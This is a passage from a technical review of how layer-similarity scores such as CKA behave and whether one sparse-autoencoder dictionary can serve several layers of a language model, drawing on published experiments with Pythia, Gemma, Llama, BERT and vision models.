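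The comparison between cosine and CKA comes from one model and one random seed, so it is weak evidence that cosine is better in general. For four of the thirteen models, Usama and Jung had to use CKA because cosine put 46–58% of the layers into a single group. They say cosine did better on Qwen2.5-7B because it compares samples individually, while CKA compares them in aggregate. Another likely reason is that after layers are deleted, the next remaining layer receives vectors it normally wouldn't. It can only use them if their directions match those of its usual inputs, and CKA doesn't test for that.

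In *StructLens*, Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026) got a more dramatic result by removing the four layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that changed the representation least. By cosine these were layers 24 to 27, and by CKA they were 24, 25, 26 and 31, the last layer. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 70.4% to 43.0% with the cosine choice and to 5.8% with the CKA choice. Oddly, CKA rated the last layer as very similar to the one before it, although the last layer stood apart in Ding and colleagues' CKA map of the closely related LLaMA3-8B. On Qwen2.5-7B Instruct, neither score was clearly better, since the CKA choice did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam (70.0% against 56.1%), but worse on GSM8K (26.3% against 35.9%).

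Merging can work quite well when it is limited to the middle layers. Ding and colleagues combined the weights of neighboring layers, leaving out the first two layers and the last. After they reduced the number of layers in LLaMA3-8B by about 20% and briefly retrained the model, its average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests fell from 70.2% to 67.0%.

### Redundant for what?

Which layers seem redundant also depends on the calibration objective, the measure of damage researchers use to choose which layers to remove. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) used two objectives to remove seven or nine layers from three models with about 8 billion parameters. When they minimized perplexity on web text, they mostly removed a continuous run of middle-to-late layers, but when they minimized the loss on commonsense questions, they removed layers scattered through the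 model.

When Kim and colleagues removed nine layers from Qwen3 8B with the simplest search method, average perplexity rose from 15.6 to 32.4 under the first objective and to 54,071 under the second. Average accuracy on six question-answering tests fell from 74.1% to nearly the same level under both, 54.7% and 53.3%. They changed the objective and the calibration text together and used one random seed, so they can't say how much each contributed. Redundancy also varies with the kind of model. In *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*, Zhang, Caesar and colleagues (2026) found it mainly in the early layers of models that reconstruct 3D scenes from images.

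A removal experiment therefore shows only that a model can do without a layer for a particular purpose. A layer that seems unnecessary for answering commonsense questions may still write features of its own, including the one an auditor is looking for.

### What the maps predict for dictionaries

The simplest prediction is that sharing a dictionary across layers should work in the middle block and fail at the ends. The CKA maps support this most directly for crosscoders, which can follow a feature as its direction changes. For a tied dictionary, the centered cosine similarities are better evidence. They suggest that a tied dictionary should work best over short runs of layers, before small changes in direction add up.

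The prediction is stronger for some models than for others. In Gemma-2-2B, where all pairs of layers have a CKA of at least 0.8, a crosscoder might work across all layers, while in Qwen3-4B the similarity covers much shorter ranges of layers. More surprisingly, Usama and Jung's grouping of early with late layers suggests that a crosscoder trained on both ends of a model might do better than one trained on an end and the middle.

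Even in the middle block, a shared dictionary will probably need more latents than an SAE trained on any one layer, because the middle layers perform different computations and are likely to write different features. CKA could easily miss these differences, since rarer features add little variance.

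## How can a similarity score mislead?

CKA can be misleadingly high or low when a researcher uses it to decide whether layers should share a dictionary. Two tables of unrelated random numbers can score 0.8, so a high score can lead the researcher to train a shared dictionary that fails. Two systems with exactly the same features can score below 0.1, so a low score can lead the researcher to train and label a separate dictionary for every layer when one would have been enough.

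### Why unrelated data can score 0.8

Suppose that X and Y each hold n token vectors with d entries, and that all entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. CKA compares XXᵀ and YYᵀ, the tables of dot products between token vectors. Each diagonal entry is the dot product of a vector with itself, which is about d. The other entries are dot products of unrelated vectors, which scatter around zero with a typical size of √d. The large diagonals therefore match in any two such tables, even though X and Y are independent.

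The n diagonal entries contribute n × d² to the numerator of CKA, while the other products mostly cancel. The squared length of each table is nd² from the diagonal plus about n²d from the rest. Therefore

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (d + n).

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a slightly more exact formula that also covers layers of different widths. For equal widths it reduces to d / (d + n + 1). Gröger and colleagues call the problem the width confounder, because at a fixed number of tokens a wider model gets a higher score. Neighbor overlap has a much lower chance level, k / (n − 1), which doesn't depend on width at all:

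| Tokens | Linear CKA of unrelated data, width 4,096 | Chance overlap of 10 nearest neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| 1,024 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |

RSA avoids the problem because it uses only pairs of different tokens, which excludes the diagonal. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, RSA's chance level stayed near zero, and SVCCA's chance level hardly changed with width.

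The inflation also affects layers that have something in common. Gröger and colleagues proved that if the number of tokens stays fixed while the width grows, measured CKA approaches 1 however weak the true similarity is. In their model of two partly related layers, the measured score is roughly the chance level plus the true score times the gap between chance and 1. At width 4,096 with 1,024 tokens, a true CKA of 0.25 would measure as about 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85.

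These figures are a worst case, since they assume that activations vary equally in every direction. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the number to put in the formula is an effective dimension,

D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance along one principal component. D equals the full width if all the variances are equal and is close to 1 if a single component dominates.

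Usama and Jung's CKA maps for Qwen2.5-7B use 512 passages and vectors with 3,584 entries. If all directions had equal variance, the chance level would be 0.87, which is above their threshold of 0.8. The actual level must be lower for many layers, since most non-adjacent pairs scored below 0.8. It would be only 0.09 if the effective dimension were 50. Shuffling the passages at one layer and recomputing CKA would show which figure is closer to the actual level, which can't be determined from the maps alone.

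Murphy and colleagues ran this kind of check when they used CKA to compare two image classifiers with people's brain responses to the same pictures. With magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields, ordinary CKA was equally high whether they matched each recording to the right picture or shuffled the recordings. A debiased version of CKA, which removes the contribution of the diagonal, was about zero for shuffled data. With functional MRI scans, debiased CKA showed a small but real similarity for the correctly matched data.

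Language model researchers can remedy this more easily because they have plenty of text. With 100,000 tokens, the width effect nearly disappears. But tokens from the same passage resemble each other, so 100,000 tokens from a few long documents help less than 100,000 unrelated ones.

### The best of many layer pairs

Researchers comparing two models usually score every pair of layers, because they don't know beforehand which layers correspond. They often report only the best score. For two models with 32 layers each, that is the highest of 1,024 scores, which would be well above the average even if every score were due to chance.

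Gröger and colleagues show that the expected excess is at most a constant times σ√(log M), where M is the number of layer pairs and σ reflects how much chance scores vary. Going from 2 layers per model to 128 multiplies the number of pairs by 4,096 but the bound by only about 2.6. In simulations with unrelated random layers, the best raw CKA was still clearly higher for the deeper models. Deep models also tend to be wide, so depth and width both make larger models look more alike.

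A map of the layers within one model has the same weakness if a researcher uses it to pick the most similar stretch of layers. The layers in that stretch will probably look more similar than they are. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the stretch on one set of text and measuring its similarity on another.

### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring what the same procedure gives when there is nothing to find. For one pair of layers, it works as follows:

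1. Compute the score s on the real data.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each token at layer A now sits next to a random token at layer B, and compute the score again. Repeat this, for example, 200 times.
3. Put all 201 scores in order and take the 191st, which marks the top 5%. This is the threshold τ.
4. Replace s by (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or by zero if s is below τ.

Shuffling removes only the link between the layers and leaves each layer's own activations unchanged, including their width and dominant directions. The last step rescales the remaining range so that a perfect match still scores 1. In the earlier example, a raw score of 0.85 with a threshold of about 0.80 becomes (0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.25, which is the true value.

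If a researcher plans to report the highest score among many layer pairs, the shuffled runs must also select the highest score. Each run applies the same shuffle to every layer of one model, recomputes the scores for all pairs and keeps the highest, and the threshold is set from these maxima. In the simulations, calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still left the scores inflated.

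Within a single model, this procedure is useful only for correcting the size of a score. Layers 5 and 20 of a transformer process the same text and share a residual stream, so a test of whether they have anything in common will nearly always find that they do. Passing the test is therefore not evidence that they share a dictionary. The shuffle also has to keep grouped data together, for instance by swapping whole passages instead of single tokens, or the threshold can come out too low.

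### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Calibration has most affected a claim about different models. In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks' representations converge on a common model of reality as the networks become more capable, even if one network learns from text and another from images. Part of their evidence was that more capable language models scored as more similar to vision models. If the hypothesis is right, one dictionary might eventually serve many models.

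Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, using 1,024 images and their captions. Some representations had eight times as many dimensions as there were samples, so the width effect could be severe. Calibration lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its best CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45. With neighbor overlap (k = 10) in place of CKA, the correlation only fell from 0.85 to 0.84. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbors, but not on the overall arrangement, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

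A correlation of 0.45 still indicates some relationship, and the correction may be too strong. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trace much of the drop to calibrating a maximum over layers. The chance level of CKA rises with effective dimension, so the layers with the highest effective dimension can set the threshold even if the best real match is at other layers. In the LLaMA-1 models, calibration turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from each model's features without comparing them to a vision model's. When they fixed the layers beforehand, at the middle or the end of each model, calibrated CKA trended in the same direction with language model size as uncalibrated CKA. It is therefore still unclear whether models converge in their overall arrangement.

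Overlap between nearest neighbors can also mislead when the dataset is small. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out that among only 1,024 images, a picture's ten nearest neighbors may not be very similar to it. Two models can agree on them because the set contains nothing closer. When the researchers searched 15 million items, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When they set the neighborhood to 1% of the items, the overlap stayed about the same regardless of the size of the set.

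Shi and colleagues object that this collapse comes at least partly from scale, because ten neighbors cover a much smaller region in a larger set. Koepke and colleagues don't dispute that the test becomes finer, but they argue that two models with the same representation should pass it at any scale. Pairs of the same kind, such as two sizes of one language model, did keep much of their agreement on the same large sets. That comparison is good evidence that vision and language models agree on broad categories but organize the details differently.

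A similar gap between coarse and fine agreement could mislead someone choosing a dictionary. Two layers might both group car names together and city names together, yet arrange the car names by different properties. A small dictionary with one latent for cars would work at both layers, but a large dictionary with latents for makes, ages and colors might not. Neighbor overlap on a thousand tokens would not show this difference. Layers of one model are more like Koepke and colleagues' same-kind pairs, so their agreement should fall less on larger sets. A researcher can check this by adding tokens while keeping k fixed.

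### When a few inputs decide the score

CKA gives the most weight to high-variance directions. If a few of these directions dominate the score, using more tokens doesn't help. In Koepke and colleagues' comparison of vision and language models, three components accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA. RSA computed from those three alone was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. The other components were similar across models of the same kind, so they weren't noise.

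Large image classifiers often have a long run of layers that all score as very similar to each other, which appears as a block in a CKA map. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, showed that a few inputs can produce an entire block. Within a block, one principal component accounts for most of the variance, so CKA is close to the squared cosine between the first components of the two layers. Most images had small values on that component, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median. In one network, these few images all had blue backgrounds, while in a network with the same design but different random starting weights, they had white backgrounds.

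These images also produced much longer activation vectors than the others throughout the block. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the 10% of images with the largest values, the block disappeared in all three training runs they examined. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough. The high scores had reflected only the layers' responses to a small group of images. Nguyen and colleagues also trained networks in which no block formed, without hurting performance on new images.

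One token with a very long vector can give two otherwise unrelated layers a high CKA score. Suppose 10,000 tokens have unrelated vectors at layers A and B, and the effective dimension is 100 at each layer. CKA is then about 0.01. If one token's vector becomes 100 times as long as the others at both layers, that token accounts for half of the variance in each layer. Because CKA depends on squared variances, the score rises to about 0.97. The other 9,999 tokens' vectors are still unrelated across the layers, so a dictionary that treated the layers as alike would be wrong about them.

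An outlier at only one layer has the opposite effect. If two layers are identical except that one token in 10,000 is 100 times as long at layer B, CKA drops from 1 to about 0.1. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) showed that, as a token of typical length moves farther away, the score approaches √D / n, which is 0.001 here. CKA also drops when a whole group of inputs moves. In a small image classifier, Davari and colleagues shifted the activations of one class in a direction that left the boundaries between classes intact. CKA fell quickly toward zero, although one linear classifier could still sort both the original and the shifted activations with over 90% accuracy.

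Davari and colleagues then retrained a classifier to produce CKA maps of their choosing while keeping its outputs the same. The original network was 85.9% accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% when nearly all layers were made to look alike and 85.4% when all layers were made to look different. They also produced maps shaped like a Christmas tree and a sword with almost no loss of accuracy. In the network with similar-looking layers, retraining had pushed part of one class far from everything else, as their theory would suggest.

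A map from a developer who had a reason to shape it is therefore poor evidence about the model. This doesn't mean that most published maps are wrong, because ordinary training doesn't aim for a particular map. For maps made in good faith, the blocks in language models still need the check that Nguyen and colleagues used, removing the tokens with the longest vectors to see whether the blocks remain.

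### How superposition lowers the score

All of these scores compare activations, but a crosscoder only needs the underlying features to fire on the same inputs. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) worked out how much the similarity of activations can differ from the similarity of the underlying features.

They describe each system by y = Az. Here z lists the strengths of F features on one input, A has one column for each feature's direction, and y is the resulting activation vector with d entries. In superposition, d is smaller than F. Suppose that two systems have exactly the same features but different directions, A and B. In the first system, the dot product between the activations for inputs i and j is

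yᵢ · yⱼ = zᵢᵀ (AᵀA) zⱼ.

AᵀA is an F-by-F table of dot products between feature directions. If all the directions had length 1 and were at right angles to each other, it would be the identity matrix, and the activations would have the same similarities as the features. With superposition, the off-diagonal entries show which features interfere with each other.

Liu and colleagues assume that the features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance. Over many inputs, the average of zzᵀ is then the identity matrix, so the features themselves drop out of the formula for CKA:

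CKA ≈ ⟨AᵀA, BᵀB⟩ / (‖AᵀA‖_F ‖BᵀB‖_F),

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds them up. This is the cosine similarity of the two interference tables. RSA based on dot products has the same limit.

Three features in two dimensions show the effect. One system spaces their directions evenly, 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a dot product of −0.5. The other puts features 1 and 2 in opposite directions and feature 3 at right angles to both. The formula gives a score of 4 / √(4.5 × 5) ≈ 0.84, although the two systems have identical features. If the second system were a rotated copy of the first, the interference would be the same and the score would be 1.

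The score can be much lower when there are many features. If two systems each represent F features in d dimensions, and the directions in the two systems are random and independent, the score is about d / (d + F), or roughly d / F when F is much larger than d. For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, it is about 0.09.

The features can still be recoverable despite such a low score. According to compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, an observer can recover k active features out of F from k ln(F/k) dimensions, up to a constant factor. With 8 of 1,000 features active at a time, that is about 39 dimensions, where CKA would be only 0.04.

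Liu and colleagues confirmed this in systems they trained so that a matching encoder could recover the features. As they packed the features into fewer dimensions, similarity between the raw activations fell, but similarity between the recovered features stayed near 1 until recovery failed. SAEs trained only on the activations also restored most of the lost similarity.

Superposition can even reverse a ranking. In another simulation, Liu and colleagues gave some pairs of systems the same 1,000 features and gave others only partly matching sets. Some partly matching pairs scored higher than pairs with identical features because they had more dimensions. By the same reasoning as before, two systems with 200 dimensions and 700 of their 1,000 features shared would score about 0.12, while two systems with 100 dimensions and all 1,000 features shared would score 0.09. A researcher who used CKA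 to choose which pair should share a crosscoder would choose the wrong one. Liu and colleagues suggest that superposition might also help explain why larger models look more alike, since they have more room for their features.

This conflicts with the work on calibration. In one of their tests, Gröger and colleagues fed the same random inputs through two unrelated random networks, some of which were purely linear. They treated the resulting CKA as spurious, and their calibration reduced it to zero. Liu and colleagues start from nearly the same setup but treat the low score as the error, because both systems contain the same features. The conflict is partly due to the inputs. Gröger and colleagues' inputs weren't sparse, so they had no features for an SAE to find. But the two groups also disagree about what should count as similar. A crosscoder can give a feature an unrelated direction at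 each layer, so Liu and colleagues' standard is the relevant one there. A tied dictionary would fail on two unrelated sets of directions, so a score near zero is correct when judging whether one would work.

### Evidence from trained networks

Liu and colleagues also tested the pretrained vision models DINO and CLIP. For each of 630 pairs of layers, they trained SAEs with a shared set of latents on the layers' activations. They then used linear regression to predict one layer's activations from either the other layer's raw activations or its latents. For most pairs, the latents predicted better, as the theory would suggest.

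This evidence is weaker than it first seems. The training objective required the latents from each layer to reconstruct the other layer as well as their own, so they were trained to do exactly what the test measured. There were also twice as many latents as activation entries, which gave the regression more predictors. Liu and colleagues tested on images they hadn't trained on, so memorization doesn't explain the result, but training a separate SAE for each layer would have made the test fairer.

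Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained a separate SAE for each model. They mainly measured similarity by pairing the neurons of one network with those of another and averaging the correlations. This score is stricter than CKA because it doesn't ignore rotation. If each neuron in one network stands for a single feature and each neuron in the other mixes three features equally, the best correlation is 1/√3, or about 0.58.

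Longon and colleagues found that toy models with 64 features mixed the same features differently when trained from different random weights. Replacing neurons with SAE latents raised the similarity score sharply for models with 16 or 32 neurons but lowered it for models with 8, possibly because those models had few features in common to begin with. As a control, they also used SAEs with random weights in the toy models, to check that the gain didn't come merely from having more and sparser dimensions. Replacing neurons with latents also raised the score in the deep layers of image classifiers trained from different starting weights.

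With linear regression, scores rose only when latents predicted neurons, and this also held when Longon and colleagues predicted human brain responses to images. These results and Liu and colleagues' simulations make a good case that superposition hides some of what separately trained networks have in common. It is less clear how much of this CKA in particular fails to measure, since a score based on matching neurons would also be low after a plain rotation.

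### Do layers of one model have the same problem?

The score of 0.09 depends on the two sets of directions being independent, but layers of one transformer are far from independent because they share a residual stream. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover correlated directions.

Their calculation extends easily to this case, though. Suppose that every feature's direction at layer 20 is a mix of its direction at layer 5 and a new random direction, so that the cosine between old and new is c. With the same assumptions about the features, the expected score is

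CKA ≈ c² + (1 − c²) × d / (d + F).

For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, CKA is 0.09 when c = 0, 0.32 when c = 0.5 and 0.83 when c = 0.9. So superposition should lower CKA only slightly between layers that keep most of their feature directions, but it could lower CKA a lot between distant layers if the directions drift far enough. The features are identical in all three cases, and a crosscoder could represent them at both layers with the same latents.

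The formula assumes that each feature turns independently. If all of them turn together, as in a rotation, their interference doesn't change and CKA stays at 1. So with a cosine of 0.9 for every feature, CKA could be 0.83 if the features turn independently or 1 if they turn together. The cosine between a token's vectors at the two layers would be about 0.9 in both cases, which makes it a better guide than CKA for a tied dictionary.

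Liu and colleagues' vision test hints that superposition does matter within a model. The test used 630 layer pairs, exactly the number that 36 sets of activations can form, so it probably included many pairs from the same network. But Liu and colleagues didn't report those pairs separately, and the doubts about jointly trained latents apply to those pairs too.

In a real transformer, layers also add features, drop them and change their strength, any of which can also lower CKA. Layers 5 and 20 could score 0.5 because they have the same features packed differently, or because half of what they represent has changed. A crosscoder would need few extra latents in the first case and many in the second. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher has to recover the features at each layer and compare them, as Liu and colleagues recommend.

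## Can one set of directions serve every layer?

A tied dictionary, in which each latent has one direction for all layers, is a direct test of whether layers represent things in the same way. If features keep their directions in the residual stream, one tied dictionary should reconstruct every layer about as well as an SAE dedicated to that layer. A latent that becomes active on a token should also stay active at later layers until something removes the feature. Experiments on small and medium-sized language models support the prediction about reconstruction better than the prediction that latents stay active.

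### One dictionary for all of BERT

In 2021, Yun and colleagues fitted a tied dictionary to BERT, a 12-layer language model that reads a whole passage at once. They pooled the activation vectors from every layer and modeled each vector x as Φα, where the columns of Φ are the dictionary's directions and α lists how strongly each is present. Their method has no encoder. For each vector, an optimization procedure searches for the non-negative strengths that minimize

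‖x − Φα‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + …),

where the second term pushes most strengths to zero. The procedure then adjusts Φ and starts again. Yun and colleagues gave rare words extra weight so that "the" and "a" would not dominate the dictionary.

Yun and colleagues averaged each direction's 1,000 largest strengths at each layer to see where BERT uses it. These averages changed smoothly with depth. Directions for word senses peaked in the early layers and then slowly faded, while directions for phrase and sentence patterns built up gradually and peaked after layer 6. Yun and colleagues interpreted the slow fading as a sign that BERT carries early features through to the end, with less weight because other features join them. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) credits them as the first to highlight this difference between shallow and deep layers in a transformer language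 model.

The smooth curves are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because the 1,000 largest strengths at layer 4 can come from different tokens than the 1,000 largest at layer 8. A direction that was active at only one layer for each token could still have a smooth curve.

Yun and colleagues also checked whether a direction keeps its meaning. They labeled ten sentence-level directions and counted how many of the 200 strongest activations at each of four layers fit the label. Six of the ten show how much the results varied:

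| Label | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African names | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Time span in years | 97% | 95.5% | 96.5% | 95.5% |
| US places written as "city, state" | 51.5% | 91.5% | 91% | 77.5% |
| List of nouns | 8% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Institution with its abbreviation | 0% | 15.5% | 39% | 63% |
| Measurement converted in parentheses | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |

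At layer 4, the label fit more than 90% of the strongest activations for three of the ten directions, but less than 20% for five. The direction for converted measurements, such as "56 inches (140 cm)", responded at layers 4 and 6 to parentheses and numbers in general. Labels were more reliable over a short range of layers. For eight of the ten directions, the label fit at least three quarters of the strongest activations at both layer 8 and layer 10.

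A label can be very accurate at the right layer. At layer 4, the strength of the direction for "left" in the sense of leaving was enough to identify the verb with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained specifically to tag parts of speech.

### The multi-layer SAE

Lawson and colleagues replaced the slow optimization with a TopK SAE and treated each layer's vector as a separate training example, so a thousand tokens in a 12-layer model give 12,000 examples. The SAE receives no information about which layer a vector came from, and it activates up to 32 latents for each one. In the main experiments, it had 64 latents for every entry of the activation vector, or 32,768 latents for the smallest model, Pythia-70m. They trained most of these SAEs on a billion tokens of text.

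| Model | FVU | Rise in cross-entropy loss in the splice test |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.097 | 0.565 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.106 | 0.432 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.081 | 0.414 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.095 | 0.404 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.106 | 0.487 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.093 | 0.759 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.210 | 1.483 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.299 | 0.347 |

The dictionaries miss about 8% to 11% of the variance in the Pythia models but 21% in Gemma and 30% in Llama. The models rank differently on the splice test, where Llama has the smallest rise in loss despite having the worst reconstruction. Gemma's loss rises by 1.483, which means that the model typically gives the correct next token less than a quarter of the probability it gave before. Gemma's SAE did this badly even though Lawson and colleagues trained it for about 2.5 billion tokens, because it was improving more slowly than the others.

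Dedicated SAEs would cause some of this damage too, so the table doesn't isolate the damage caused by sharing. To measure that, Lawson and colleagues trained dedicated SAEs with the same settings on the three smallest Pythia models. At every layer except the last, which they left out of the comparison, the multi-layer SAE did about as well as the SAE dedicated to that layer. In Pythia-70m, the dedicated SAEs for the other five layers have 163,840 latents in total, five times as many as the multi-layer SAE.

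This is good evidence that one dictionary can reconstruct all the layers of a small model, but it doesn't show that the layers share features. With 32,768 latents and six layers, the SAE could have a separate set of over 5,000 latents for each layer, perhaps with little loss in reconstruction quality. To rule this out, researchers have to check which layers each latent is active in.

### Across many tokens and on a single token

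Lawson and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over the layers. They treated the layer number L as a random quantity, weighted by how active the latent J is at each layer, and calculated its variance in two ways. One pools all the tokens on which the latent fires, and the other takes each token T separately. They then reported two ratios:

pooled spread = E[Var(L | J)] / Var(L)

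single-token spread = E[Var(L | J, T)] / E[Var(L | J)]

If a model has six layers, numbered 0 to 5, that are equally active overall, the total variance of the layer number L is about 2.9. A latent that fires only at layer 1 on half of its tokens and only at layer 4 on the other half has a pooled variance of 2.25, so its pooled spread is 77% of the total. Its single-token spread is 0 because it fires at only one layer on any given token. If it fired equally at both layers on every token, its pooled spread would still be 77%, but its single-token spread would be 100% of its pooled variance.

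The pooled spread was 54% to 88% and broadly increased with model size, so the SAE doesn't simply have separate latents for each layer. The single-token spread was only about 1% to 10%. A latent was typically active at one layer for one token and at a different layer for another, whereas Lawson and colleagues had expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on.

The second ratio can make latents look more short-lived than they are, because variance grows with the square of distance. In a 24-layer model with a pooled spread of 80%, the single-token spread would be only about 8% even if every latent stayed active for six consecutive layers on each token. The better evidence for short-lived latents is a map of activations on one prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave", in which most latents were active at a single layer. The result was similar in GPT-2 small, Gemma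 and Llama, but it would be more convincing with a count, over many prompts, of how many consecutive layers each latent stays active.

### The tuned-lens test

Direction drift could explain why latents switch off, since a latent with a fixed direction can't follow a feature whose direction changes between layers. Lawson and colleagues tested this with the tuned lens, which uses a learned linear map plus an offset for each layer. Each map translates that layer's vectors into the form used at the last layer, and is trained to make the translated vector predict the same next token as the full model.

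They translated every vector before giving it to the encoder, and reversed the translation after decoding. If the layers had been using different directions for the same features, this should have let latents stay active across more layers.

| Model | FVU, standard | FVU, tuned lens | Loss increase, standard | Loss increase, tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.097 | 0.030 | 0.565 | 0.274 |
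| Pythia-160m | 0.106 | 0.088 | 0.432 | −0.080 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.081 | 0.073 | 0.414 | 0.827 |

Reconstruction improved in all three models, but sharing did not clearly increase. The pooled spread fell to between 37% and 41%, while the single-token spread rose. Part of that rise may be an artifact, because the pooled variance is the denominator of the single-token ratio. If the pooled variance falls by a third and nothing else changes, the single-token ratio rises by half. In the activation maps, latents were active at modestly more layers.

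The better FVU is also hard to interpret because Lawson and colleagues calculated it on the translated vectors, and a linear map can shrink the directions that are hardest to reconstruct. The negative loss for Pythia-160m means that the model predicted text slightly better with reconstructed activations than with its own, but the reconstruction wasn't necessarily more faithful. In Pythia-70m, the lens reduced the loss but did not bring the predictions closer to the original model's.

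This evidence is not enough to reject direction drift, because the tuned lens may not line up the layers' features at all. The lens is trained only to predict the next token well, which doesn't require preserving features that matter for something else. Lawson and colleagues also tried it with dedicated SAEs on Pythia-70m. With the lens, an SAE trained on one layer worked worse on the others, when it should have worked better if the lens had lined up the features.

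A rotation would make a cleaner test, since it can't shrink any direction. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) used one to compare copies of a small transformer trained from different random seeds. An SAE trained on one copy did worse than guessing the mean when applied to another copy's activations. After a single rotation, fitted by the orthogonal Procrustes method, it explained 97.6% to 99.0% of the variance. But the same SAE also explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with matching mean and covariance. Most of the recovery could therefore come from aligning the high-variance directions, and the individual features may not match. Repeating this test between the layers of one model would require the same noise control.

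### Why do latents switch off?

If direction drift were gradual, a tied dictionary would probably contain several near-copies of the same latent, each pointing in a slightly different direction to suit different depths. Lawson and colleagues looked for near-copies by computing the cosine between every pair of decoder directions. They compared the results with two artificial dictionaries, one of random directions and one of noisy copies of a smaller random set. The real dictionaries were much closer to the one with random directions. In Pythia-70m, the average cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbor was 0.275, an angle of 74 degrees. So gradual drift is unlikely to be the main reason that latents switch off. The check would miss features that turn a long way at once, because the old and new directions would look unrelated.

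Changing content is a more natural explanation for some latents. Attention keeps bringing in information from other tokens, and Lawson and colleagues suggest that a position may mostly encode its own token at first and the surrounding context later. The labels that Yun and colleagues tested at four layers fit this explanation. So do the results of *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), which studies latents that fire on a large share of tokens. In early layers these latents track things such as position in the text, in middle layers they represent more conceptual properties, and in the final layers most of them help control the output.

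Changing content is a better explanation for new latents switching on than for old ones switching off, because an early feature stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it.

The TopK rule could switch a latent off even if its feature hasn't changed. Suppose a feature contributes 2 units to the stream, and the stream's vector grows from length 10 to length 20 as later layers add to it. Lawson and colleagues rescale vectors before encoding them, so the feature's share falls from 0.2 to 0.1. If 32 other latents now have higher scores, the rule sets the latent to zero. Shi and colleagues note that a fixed count gives every example the same number of active latents, even if some examples contain more structure. Layers may well differ in the same way, with later ones holding more features at once.

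This explanation has some support. When Lawson and colleagues let more latents fire on each vector, the average latent was active at more layers, up to a point. But that count pools all tokens, and allowing more latents to fire makes them fire more often at every layer, so the increase is partly automatic.

Competition for slots seems at least as plausible as direction drift, and it would be much less of a problem, because the feature would still be readable along its old direction. A researcher could tell the two apart by checking a latent's score just after it switches off. The latent has lost its slot if the score has barely changed but now ranks 40th, whereas a collapsed score means the feature has changed direction or disappeared. A researcher could also train with BatchTopK, a variant that lets the number of active latents differ between examples.

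### Using one layer's SAE at another

A simpler test of shared directions is to train an SAE at one layer and apply it unchanged at another. In the three Pythia models that Lawson and colleagues tested this way, each SAE worked best at its own layer. The multi-layer SAE was more consistent across layers than any of them. In Pythia-410m, the results changed sharply between the SAE trained on layer 4 and the one trained on layer 5, so compatibility doesn't always decline gradually as layers get farther apart.

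*Efficient Training of Sparse Autoencoders for Large Language Models via Layer Groups* (Ghilardi, Belotti and Molinari, 2024) cites the group's earlier work on transfer learning, which uses one trained network to speed up the training of another. That work found that SAEs transfer between layers of the same model, to both later and earlier layers. Transfer requires less similarity between layers than sharing a dictionary does, because the second SAE can still adjust its directions. The finding suggests that nearby layers need similar dictionaries, but not necessarily the same one.

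### One SAE for each group of layers

Researchers can divide a model's layers into groups and train one SAE for each group, a compromise between one dictionary for the whole model and one for every layer. The main attraction is having fewer parameters to train. Ghilardi and colleagues calculate that an SAE for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 latents per activation entry, has about 1.07 billion parameters. SAEs for all 32 layers would have about 34 billion in total, more than four times as many as the model itself.

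The first version of their method used only Pythia-160M. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2025), in *Group-SAE*, extended it to Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. The extended method works as follows:

1. Measure the average angular distance (the angle divided by 180 degrees) between every pair of layers over 10 million tokens.
2. Start with every layer in its own group and keep merging the two closest groups. The distance between two groups is the distance between their two most different layers, which prevents a long chain of gradually changing layers from ending up together.
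3. For each possible number of groups, find the largest distance inside each group and average these over the groups. This is the average maximum angular distance, or AMAD.
4. Choose the smallest number of groups with an AMAD below 0.2, which is 36 degrees, and train one SAE for each group.

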